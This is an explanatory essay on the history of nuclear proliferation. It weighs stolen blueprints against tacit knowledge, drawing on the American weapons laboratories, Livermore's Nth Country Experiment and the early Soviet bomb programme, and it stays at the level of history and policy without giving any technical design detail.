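# Blueprints and people in the spread of nuclear weapons

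## What a bomb programme needs and which parts can be written down

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and a handful of other states have built weapons or nuclear explosives since. Several of these countries' programmes, and some that never produced a bomb, had papers from another country's programme, including reports, drawings, parts lists and, in a few cases, a complete weapon design.

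Countries that held such a design have fared very differently. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and set off a close copy four years later. Libya bought the design of a Chinese bomb from the illicit supply network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, and never built anything from it. Since both countries had a design, the obvious place to look for an explanation is what else each government already had when the design arrived. That requires knowing what a bomb programme consists of.

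### The parts of a programme

A bomb programme needs fissile material, which means enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only a small share of the isotope (the variant of the element) that a bomb requires, and enrichment is the industrial process that raises that share. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, which chemists must then separate from the used fuel. Most of a programme's money goes on making these materials. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending on the wartime American programme to the end of 1945 at about $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and $390 million for Hanford, the Washington State site that made plutonium. Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, cost $74 million, less than a twentieth of the other two together.

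A weapon design is a plan for the explosive device and does not cover how to make its fissile material. There are two types of fission weapon. A gun-type weapon fires one piece of fissile material into another so that together they can sustain a chain reaction. An implosion weapon uses explosives to squeeze the fissile material until it can sustain one.

The next stage is engineering and production, in which metallurgists, machinists, explosives chemists and electrical engineers turn a drawing into parts and the parts into a weapon. They test components and assemblies along the way, usually without nuclear material, and most programmes have ended this stage with a full nuclear explosion. The whole programme also needs an organisation that finds the money, hires the staff, chooses between technical routes and notices when something has gone wrong.

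In his 2013 article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis listed the requirements of a bomb programme as physicists and chemists, plants, money, computing power, a test site and institutions able to manage large-scale construction. The article is mostly about something missing from that list, the knowledge people acquire by building a bomb.

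### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

The term for such knowledge, "tacit knowledge", comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." The standard example is riding a bicycle: a cyclist can keep his balance without being able to explain how, and may even have the wrong theory of how he does it. In another of Polanyi's examples, medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but may still be unable to recognise it until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi accepted that teachers pass on skills, but argued that this works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow the instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not put into words.

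Polanyi had a political stake in the idea. Dennis explains that Polanyi feared state planning of science, and that if scientific skill was too personal for a state to possess, only working scientists could run research. His observation can still be right even if one rejects his politics.

In 1971 the British sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser, and he asked their scientists how they had learned to do it. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that none of them had got a laser working from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several had tried. They succeeded after visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or after a member of staff moved between laboratories. Even the laboratories that passed on the knowledge did not fully understand their own lasers. One gave out the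 equations for a pair of electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one group found impossible. Another group filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave an example of what the written sources lacked. A circuit diagram shows a line between two components but not how long the wire should be. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the heavier component close to the other. People with only the diagram stood the heavier component on the bench, which made the wire too long, and their laser did not fire.

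The study applies imperfectly to stolen papers, because the journal articles left some things out on purpose. A scientist at the laboratory that invented the laser told Collins that you publish enough to prove you have done it but never enough for others to follow. The writer of a secret internal report doesn't have this reason to withhold details, so stolen reports should be somewhat more useful than journal articles, though the laser study doesn't show how much more. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Collins later described a slower case, in which Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and attributed part of the delay to gaps in tacit knowledge.

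Two sociologists at Edinburgh, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, then asked whether the same held for nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Most later writing on the subject responds to this paper or builds on it, and MacKenzie reprinted it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The 1995 paper defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols, and so can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated completely in that way, so it is hard to pass on without the person who has it.

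The bracket in that definition matters because it groups knowledge that nobody can write down with knowledge that nobody has yet bothered to. The length of the laser's wire was the second kind, since Collins's scientists could have explained in a sentence that it mattered once they knew. Machines can also replace some skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the technique for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands" and now comes as a machine with a training course. So the share of a bomb programme that fits on paper can change, and evidence from the 1940s may overstate how much was impossible to write down in later decades.

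Even so, it is fairly clear which parts of a programme can be written down. Weapon designs, plant drawings and measured results can all be put on paper. Skill in casting, machining and assembly can be only partly written down, and a reader without some training may not be able to use even that part. Fissile material cannot be written down, and nor can an organisation, beyond its chart.

### Two predictions

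The 1995 article is useful because it gives historians something to check. Suppose explicit knowledge were enough. A country with fissile material, textbook physics and a detailed diagram with practical instructions would then find the rest straightforward. If tacit knowledge matters, MacKenzie and Spinardi expect two things instead:

- People must create the skill anew wherever no experienced person passes it on, and there is no reason in principle for this to be easier than it was the first time.
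- Copies will differ from their originals, because the copyists fill the gaps in the instructions with methods of their own.

Both predictions could hold for reasons other than missing skill. A country may take years over a copy because it has to build reactors and factories that the original owner already had. A copy may differ because its makers altered it deliberately, for example to make it safer. MacKenzie and Spinardi also grant that what programmes lacked might have been ordinary explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering, which the physicists had not thought to look up. They think the historical record points the other way, but only tentatively, since the historians they relied on were not asking this question. They also concede that the first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the craft were very hard to acquire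 without a teacher.

The article became famous for the conclusion MacKenzie and Spinardi drew from the same premises. They held that if weapon design stopped for long enough, and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". In their view, a state that wanted them back would have to do something closer to inventing them again than to looking up how to make them. Writers on disarmament still use the idea, among them Ritchie (2023) in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*.

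### What sets the pace

A lack of tacit knowledge is one of several things that may hold a programme back. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists nuclear materials, trained personnel, design and engineering knowledge, and equipment as separate technical hurdles for would-be nuclear states. Analysts disagree about which hurdle matters most, and some would add management to the list.

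Governments that classify weapon data act as if information sets the pace, and they have a case. Midway through the war Los Alamos learned from its own measurements that the gun-type plutonium weapon it had planned would not work, and it had to reorganise itself around implosion. That finding fits in a sentence, and a country that read the sentence could skip the detour. On the other hand, MacKenzie and Spinardi judged by the mid-1990s that much of the relevant explicit knowledge was irrevocably public, and no rush of new nuclear states had followed. (This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since most states have never tried.)

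The case that skilled people matter rests on Collins's study of lasers and on the weapon designers themselves, who told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their judgement went beyond anything in their documents or computer programs. Dennis makes a moderate version of this claim, that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but will not stop. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, adds that successful states have almost never hired foreigners for significant parts of the work, relying instead on their own scientists, many of whom had first trained abroad.

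The best early evidence on management comes from the United States. News of fission arrived there around the turn of 1939, and President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that accomplished little. In Dennis's account, real work began only in June 1940, with the arrival of Vannevar Bush and a new body for defence research, and the full project later went to General Leslie Groves, who had just built the Pentagon. Much the same physicists were available throughout. But better management does not explain all the progress, because Bush also learned of British work on the bomb in the meantime.

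Most of the effort in building the first atomic bombs went into producing fissile material. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the workforce that built Hanford's plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000. Making the bomb itself was still harder than the physicist Eugene Wigner expected. Edward Teller recalled that Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos because the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium, but the laboratory ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe control over fissile material as the most prominent barrier to proliferation up to the time they wrote.

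These answers overlap. Enriching uranium takes skill and management, so a shortage of material often results from a shortage of one of those. Comparing the Soviet Union with Libya doesn't separate the answers either, because the Soviet Union had more physicists, more industry and a far more capable weapons organisation. The comparison counts against the view that information is sufficient, but it doesn't show which of the other factors mattered. Showing that requires comparing programmes that were alike in most respects and differed in one.

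### Four uses of a document

A reader can do four things with a document from somebody else's programme.

A reader can learn from a document that something is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child who sees an older sister ride a bicycle. The child gains none of her skill by watching, but will not conclude after the first falls that the task is hopeless. Governments have also learned this without a document. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb could work, and Britain's test of 1952 persuaded doubters in France that a country other than a superpower could build one.

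Written accounts can help a later programme narrow the routes to a bomb. The Manhattan Project pursued two fissile materials and two families of weapon side by side because nobody knew which would succeed. In August 1945 the American government published a general history of the project, the Smyth Report, which disclosed that both materials had been produced. A later programme could choose one and save the cost of the other, which takes very little practical skill, only the authority to cancel work.

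He can copy a design. People who worry about stolen blueprints usually have this use in mind, and it is the one the two predictions apply to, because a copyist has to supply whatever the drawing leaves out.

A country that has another programme's detailed numerical results can quickly check whether its own measurements are sound. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos could reconstruct the bomb's layout largely from memory after the war, but the detailed results had stayed in America, and Britain had to repeat the experiments. Checking results this way requires a laboratory that is already producing measurements, so it helps the most advanced programmes most and is almost no help to a country that has only bought the papers.

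### Why time saved is hard to estimate

The natural way to value a document is by how much later the programme would have succeeded without it. Nobody can observe that delay, and other countries' programmes are poor comparisons. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that design time depends on the urgency of the work and on the resources, equipment and skills available, and they rule out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon". Even the starting date is debatable. Their chronology begins the Soviet programme in 1945, although Soviet physicists had been at work on a small scale during the war.

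The larger difficulty is that design and material proceed in parallel. Say that a working design would be ready after *D* years and enough fissile material after *M* years. The first bomb cannot come before the later of the two. If a stolen document shortens the design work by *s* years, then

time saved = max(*M*, *D*) − max(*M*, *D* − *s*).

If a design needs five years and the material needs four, a document that cuts two years from the design saves the programme only one year, because it must then wait for the material. If the material needs six years, the same document saves nothing. The formula is too simple, though, because a document may also help with the material, by narrowing the routes to it or by describing a plant. In that case *M*, the time needed for the material, also falls, and the saving can be much larger than from the weapon drawings alone.

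The record hardly allows a separate estimate of *D*, because almost every programme made its own fissile material while it designed its weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi name one exception, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which could draw on the national stock. Elsewhere the material cost so much more than the design that managers had no reason to economise on design work and every reason to keep improving the odds that the first test would succeed. Countries therefore probably spent more years on design than they strictly needed.

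## Evidence from the American weapons laboratories

The American weapons laboratories got their fissile material from plants elsewhere, so their history comes closer than most to showing what weapon design alone requires. Their staff also recorded what they expected the work to involve, and in the 1960s one laboratory ran an experiment on the question.

### What the physicists expected

In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, wrote that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plans for a laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the plans had room for six theorists with six assistants, twelve experimentalists with fourteen assistants, and five secretaries, a total of 43 people. Oppenheimer enlarged the plans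 slightly by adding a small engineering and machining facility. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

The forecasters understood the physics. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures that already contained the basic idea of the bomb. When the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky argued that a fission weapon would be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one, the physicists correctly calculated that it would be at least a thousand times as powerful.

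The physicists at Los Alamos had misjudged the work. They had assumed, for example, that they could buy a gun for the gun-type weapon from the military. Neither the Army nor the Navy made anything suitable, so Los Alamos had to do most of the designing and testing itself, with advice from the Navy's senior gun designer. For implosion, the physicists had to study how materials flow under pressure, and their early efforts were "too formal and mathematical". They got much of the physical intuition they needed from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in the subject. To study the first tiny samples of plutonium, the laboratory hired an entomologist and several other biologists, because they were good at handling small specimens.

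Not all of the growth from 43 to 3,000 is evidence for tacit knowledge. Some of it came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos rather than beside the reactors, a job that wasn't in Manley's plan. Some came from the failure of the plutonium gun, which exposed a gap in the physics that a later programme could read about. The forecast does show that people with an excellent grasp of the theory can badly misjudge how much work it takes to turn the theory into a weapon. Taylor and the entomologist are better evidence for the importance of skill, because Los Alamos needed them for things they had learned to do in other jobs.

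### Livermore's first tests

The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. No formal security barrier separated it from Los Alamos, so staff with the right clearances could read the diagrams, data and reports that the older laboratory had accumulated over nine years. Few of them had designed a weapon before. The core of the staff was about forty people from Berkeley, around twenty of them physicists who had just finished their doctorates.

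Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that the device's tower remained standing. A year later, Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

Dennis uses Livermore's failed 1953 tests as an example of how hard it is to build a bomb, even for well-trained people in the same country with the same classified papers as Los Alamos. The example is weaker than it looks, as Dennis partly acknowledges, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Both devices used a novel material in the hope of making weapons smaller, and they could have failed because that idea was bad, however skilled the builders were.

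Comparisons with other first tests suggest that the novelty of Livermore's first device was important. The Soviet Union's first test, of a near-copy of the Los Alamos design, worked, although nobody in the Soviet programme had worked at an American laboratory. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, every other country's first test up to then had also worked. Livermore also tested its first device within seven months of opening, whereas the Soviet team spent four years preparing. Because Livermore drew on the national stock of fissile material, it could presumably take risks that a country with enough for only one bomb could not.

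Still, two and a half years is a long time for a laboratory that had the complete written record and did not have to make its own material. Personal relations may explain part of the delay. Los Alamos staff resented criticism from Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, and felt that the new laboratory's people had taken credit for the first hydrogen bomb explosion. Livermore's first director said that the Los Alamos leadership treated them correctly and gave them some technical help, but working together face to face was often awkward. If tacit knowledge passes mostly through such contact, Livermore had too little contact, even with all the documents. Separating this effect from that of Livermore's novel designs would require knowing how quickly it could have built a Los Alamos weapon, which it never tried to do.

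### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to talk of the "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of other states might follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by the 1970s. Livermore's managers decided to test how far a newcomer could get. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) gives the aim as establishing whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The yield had to be "militarily significant", which the participants were told only meant that a small number of the weapons should give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations.

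The report's editor, James Frank, was a veteran Livermore weapons designer who handled the technical correspondence with the participants. The government released the report in the 1990s with long passages blacked out, including Frank's main conclusions and the list of publications the participants had read.

The experiment began in May 1964 with two physicists working half time, David Dobson of Berkeley and David Pipkorn of Illinois, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, who had a doctorate from Wisconsin and was serving in the Army, joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember having heard of implosion. In his job interview, Selden had tried to show all the nuclear physics he knew, and was puzzled that the interviewer did not seem to mind how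 little it was.

American law makes any new bomb design secret from the moment it exists, so the three participants in the Nth Country Experiment needed security clearances even to work from public sources. The laboratory kept them apart from its own designers. All questions and answers had to be in writing, to prevent "such well known security leaks as raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, a transcript of the briefings that followed).

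Even so, the designers picked up hints and kept a list of them. Once a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that somebody had sent out before getting clearance, and the designers inferred that the seminar's subject mattered to the laboratory. Dobson observed that colleagues' remarks were informative only because the colleagues knew about weapons. A country that has a foreign document gets a similar benefit, since the document shows what people in a successful programme thought worth writing down.

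The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year. The three had a first complete design at the end of 1965, and later wrote that they would have submitted it if they had known how long a better one would take. They delivered their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Dobson and colleagues attributed almost half of that time to writing the report and other documentation.

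The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could have finished sooner with a gun-type weapon. They chose implosion partly because it seemed to have more potential and partly because it was a more "challenging and hence appealing problem". F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, called this a logical choice for a scientist but added that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results. A first design could therefore take less than the three years spent on this one.

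### How the laboratory judged the design

In April 1967 Livermore's test group told the designers to assume that their device had exploded and gave them the results. The committee that oversaw the experiment threw a party for the sixth member of the nuclear club, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". The yield would have been comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), a press release from the National Security Archive, a Washington research organisation that works to get secret documents released. The press release drew on journalists' interviews with the participants. The National Security Archive (2025) quoted Dobson's memory of Frank telling the designers that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang".

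Eby and Germain were more reserved. They ran the design through the laboratory's computer programs, which the three designers had not been allowed to use, and the output disagreed with two of the designers' figures. The passages that would explain the disagreement are still secret. According to one sentence that was released, "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted" because the result was so sensitive. So the three had designed something that would probably have exploded with great force, but they could not reliably predict its yield.

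The participants in the experiment thought their design was credible without a test. Livermore's calculations showed they were right, but weapons designers had checked and corrected the programs used for those calculations against real nuclear explosions. A country in the position the experiment simulated would have no such programs to check its design, and would have to rely on its own judgment or test the weapon.

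### What the experiment left out

Frank divided the task of a would-be nuclear state into two major technical problems, making the nuclear material and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt only with the second and left out much of it. One rule told the designers to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape", so that the design would not depend on procurement or manufacture. Nobody obtained any plutonium or built any part of the device.

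An appendix to Frank's report gives some idea of the scale of the missing work. It estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year in running costs, including the salaries of several hundred people. Dobson and Selden later told journalists that their design had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to build it, but the experiment did not test whether the shop's machinists could have learned to work plutonium.

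The designers also had help with the work itself. The committee stood in for the experimental and computing staff that a real programme would employ, and senior Livermore people answered the written requests. A rule barred them from volunteering information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, asked whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way. But the people answering knew how to do such calculations and experiments, and the rules promised the best possible response. A poor country would have to find such people itself, and its first answers might be wrong.

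The arrangement also held the designers back. They spent a lot of time wording their requests, and early on they put some off for fear of looking foolish in front of senior staff. Frank thought they missed something vital by never having to explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of equally talented people. People in a real programme would also have learned from building the device, and could have changed the design as they went.

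When people at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore selected its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and it judged these three to be in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Because there was no second team of weaker physicists or of engineers for comparison, there is no way to tell how much their ability mattered.

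The three granted that wartime Los Alamos had more people, more experience and some of the best physicists in the world. Their own advantages were that they knew a bomb could be built and could read the large literature on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. This gave them two of the four uses of a document, proof of possibility and a narrower choice of routes, without any secret document. If so, a stolen design would have saved a comparable team at most the three person-years this team spent on its design, plus whatever help it got from Livermore's support staff.

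Frank himself did not conclude that information was enough. In the introduction to the briefings, heard by audiences at the CIA and elsewhere in Washington, he described a widespread post-war belief in a secret that one country could pass to another "on a few pieces of paper". He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would regard transferring knowledge and understanding as much more difficult, and at least as important to a design programme.

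Less formal evidence from amateurs supports the same conclusion. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention a 1946 report that a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest had worked out the size of an atomic bomb from the Smyth Report. Later, undergraduates at Princeton and MIT reportedly drafted "roughly feasible" weapon designs from unclassified documents, as did scientists awaiting clearance at the weapons laboratories. These stories are much weaker evidence than the Nth Country Experiment, since nobody seems to have examined the students' work as carefully, but they make it less likely that the Livermore result was a fluke.

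### What weapons designers say about their work

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and the specialists who supported their computer models. The interviews were unclassified and covered how people design weapons, not the features of any particular weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly describe American practice in the late 1980s.

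By then designers relied heavily on explicit knowledge in the form of computer programs, which they call codes. These had 100,000 to a million lines and ran on some of the fastest machines in the world, but the designers said they were approximations that left out important physics. One estimated that the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50 per cent. Laboratories adjusted them against the results of nuclear tests, and counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were mainly to check the physics and the models.

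The designers said they filled the gap with judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which changes to a weapon would matter. One had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but had given up, explaining that "It's too dynamic". New designers learned by working beside senior ones. Interviewees thought a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

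On this account, very few people have the skill. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War, which matches the first interviewee's late-1980s figure but not the peak of eighty. Judgement was also collective, because a design had to get past senior colleagues before it was tested. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that about one proposal in twenty reached a test, and that grown men had wept at how theirs were received.

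Designers also worked on weapons after they went into production. Factories sent them reports on scratched or dented parts, and they decided whether each flaw mattered. At Livermore in the late 1980s, they handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. According to one source on manufacture, "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and plant workers learned to fill the gaps. The United States had this problem even when copying its own designs, with the fullest documentation of any country.

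### Could the designers have been exaggerating?

When MacKenzie and Spinardi did their research, the United States was moving towards a ban on nuclear testing, and many designers opposed it. If judgement comes from testing, a ban will eventually destroy it, so these designers had a reason to stress judgement. They may also have wanted to think of their profession as a rare art. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise both possibilities.

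Their reply is that people with different interests gave the same account. A minority in the laboratories favoured a test ban, and its members did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. One might have expected the computer specialists to argue that their codes were adequate, but none did, and some gave good reasons why the codes were not. This answers the crudest version of the objection, that the designers made up the importance of tacit knowledge to save the test programme. It is less convincing against the subtler objection that everyone they interviewed belonged to the same small community and might have absorbed its picture of itself.

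There is also a little evidence from events. In 1958 the United States stopped testing for three years. Older staff recalled that confidence in the computer models grew during the pause, especially among younger colleagues as senior people left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the models had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons, and people began to doubt much of the arsenal. This account also comes from people with a stake in testing, but a wrong prediction is harder to attribute to self-interest than an opinion about one's own craft.

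A second, more serious objection is that all but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on advanced weapons, which pack a large yield into a small, light device. Designers speak of working "near the cliff", where a slight departure from plan can ruin the weapon's performance. Everyone agrees that experience matters for such designs. Simple, heavy weapons are different, and one source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "much of the physics of nuclear weapons is quite forgiving". They accept the point and turn from the interviews to the history of other countries' first bombs to address it.

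### How both can be right

The three beginners in the experiment did in under three years what the experts interviewed say takes up to ten years to learn, but they had a much easier job. They were not asked for a small weapon, and their design was too big for a missile, though an aircraft or a truck could have carried it. The committee passed it because its yield would have been of the same order as Hiroshima's, a far looser standard than the designers' 25 per cent. Eby and Germain found that the three were weak at predicting their design's yield, as an experienced designer would expect.

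The beginners also gained experience as they worked. They had expected some calculations in the autumn of 1965 to be a month or two of finishing off, but wrote that these brought them to "a completely new level of understanding". They learned more from writing the final report. They seem to have acquired judgement without a teacher, which MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument allows for. They did so faster than MacKenzie and Spinardi's warning that re-creating a skill need not be easier than creating it might suggest, perhaps because so much of the physics was in print by then.

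Most importantly, the three physicists only designed a weapon and did not build one. Much of the growth at Los Alamos had been in engineering, and people interviewed in the late 1980s often mentioned machinists, production plants and scratched parts. The evidence suggests that, by the 1960s, a few very good physicists could design a basic weapon from public sources, and that experience mattered most for advanced weapons and for building any design reliably. The American evidence does not show how much skill it takes to build a basic weapon from a sound drawing.

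Experts have long disagreed about whether a small group could build an improvised nuclear weapon. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, warned that a small group with stolen fissile material could make a crude bomb using ordinary equipment and published knowledge. Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb built secretly in a garage as a myth. Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which still held that a terrorist group could succeed, but only if it included people with real expertise in several separate fields and experience of the practical work. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought it possible for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. All of them assumed that the group already had fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that they could not rule out a route to a crude weapon that needed little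 skill, though they knew of nobody who had tried.

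## The Soviet Union: a stolen design and the four years it took to copy

The Soviet crash programme began with a stolen description of the American plutonium bomb, and on 29 August 1949 Soviet physicists exploded their copy. Goncharov and Ryabev (2001), in *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, count six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the first American bombs, and four more to the Soviet one. If we count instead from June 1940, when by Dennis's account real American work began, the Americans took five years to invent the bomb and the Soviet Union took four to copy it. Copying took that long partly because the war had wrecked the western Soviet Union. The other reasons concern what the stolen papers contained, who was allowed to read them, and what no paper could have supplied.

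### The first papers

The Soviet Union had good nuclear physicists before it obtained any secrets from abroad. Most of them came from Leningrad, where Abram Ioffe had built up a school of physics between the wars. Some had also trained abroad, including Yuli Khariton, who took his doctorate at Cambridge and later designed the Soviet bomb. In 1939 and 1940 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published openly. Peierls relied on the same paper when he and Otto Frisch told the British government that a bomb was possible. The historian David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) was the first full account of the programme, tells this story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly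 all the Soviet work.

In July 1941 the MAUD committee, the British group that had examined Frisch and Peierls's argument, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. Vannevar Bush briefed President Roosevelt on the findings in October, and Roosevelt told him to go ahead. The report reached Moscow the same month through John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies, but the Soviet government did not act on it. Holloway attributes this to the German army's advance on Moscow and to the suspicion of Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the Cambridge spies were passing him disinformation. The Chinese historian Zhang (2023), using documents that Russia has since declassified, gives another reason in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, which is that Beria worried the matter would set Britain and the Soviet Union at odds.

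By Zhang's account, secrecy within the Soviet government then wasted most of another year. The intelligence services kept almost all the material to themselves. In May 1942 military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences whether the foreign research could lead to a weapon. The Academy, whose physicists could have judged the stolen reports but had not been shown any, replied that it had no information about foreign research and thought a weapon unlikely during the war.

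Stalin signed an order restarting uranium research on 28 September 1942. Ioffe had drafted it with Sergei Kaftanov, a science official who had seen bomb calculations in a notebook taken from a captured German general. Beria's own report, drafted in March, reached Stalin eight days after the order. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, finally gave the intelligence to a physicist, Igor Kurchatov of Ioffe's institute. Kurchatov concluded that very good scientists had written the British report, that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that Soviet research had fallen behind in every respect. The following February the government put him in charge.

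### How Kurchatov used the papers

Little was in place when Kurchatov took over. A progress report from that month, *Report of Secretariat of Council of People's Commissars of USSR* (1943, Wilson Center Digital Archive), lists the tasks in Stalin's order and the results so far. Ioffe's institute had set up a laboratory, but the enrichment equipment was still being planned or was months late. Two lathes had not arrived because the Academy of Sciences had never sent in the request.

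The papers were most useful in 1943, while Kurchatov was deciding what to work on. Zhang traces several of his choices to them. Before the war Soviet physicists had settled on a type of reactor that needed enriched uranium, which they did not have. Reports of British and American work led Kurchatov to give priority to reactors that run on natural uranium. He also learned that such reactors produce plutonium, so a country could make a bomb without enriching uranium. For enrichment he preferred the method the British and Americans had found most promising, and he had other groups check the alternatives. He told Mikhail Pervukhin, an official who oversaw the project, that espionage had let Soviet scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes the remark.

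Kurchatov also used the stolen figures to check his own. In the spring of 1943 he made calculations to test what the spies had reported about plutonium, and he sent back lists of points he wanted more detail on. By early 1944 his laboratory's estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need agreed with the intelligence. That May he reported that the problem had a technical solution, contrary to the common Soviet opinion.

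Very few people knew where the figures came from. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues, so he suggested promising lines of research in seminars and left the physicists to do the work themselves. His suggestions earned him a reputation for brilliant intuition. Many scientists believed that another secret group was working on the same problem. Khariton saw some of the papers, but most of the people who built the bomb had only Kurchatov's hints.

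By 1944 the Soviet project had far more intelligence material than it could use. That summer military intelligence delivered drawings and test records from the first American reactor. In September Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had spent a month on new material running to 3,000 pages, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). In the same letter, translated by the Wilson Center as *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944), he called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory". The worst shortages were in raw materials and enrichment, and the organisations that should have been helping did not think the problem important. His laboratory had begun the year with about a hundred people, including support staff. Kurchatov wanted somebody powerful enough to make the ministries cooperate,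 and in December Beria took over the project himself.

### The Los Alamos papers

Klaus Fuchs, who moved to Los Alamos in 1944 as a member of the British team, was the most valuable Soviet source there. Theodore Hall, an American physicist still in his teens, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on accounts of implosion. In Canada, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, code-named Alek, handed over a speck of a rare uranium isotope.

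Fuchs reported that plutonium would not work in a gun-type weapon, a finding that had upset Los Alamos's plans. As Holloway explains, this was completely new to Soviet physicists, who had had no plutonium samples to analyse. They would presumably have discovered it themselves once they had some, probably after working on the wrong weapon, as the Americans did. Fuchs also supplied a detailed description and a sketch of the implosion bomb. According to Zhang, Soviet designers had studied only the gun method and first heard of implosion from their spies.

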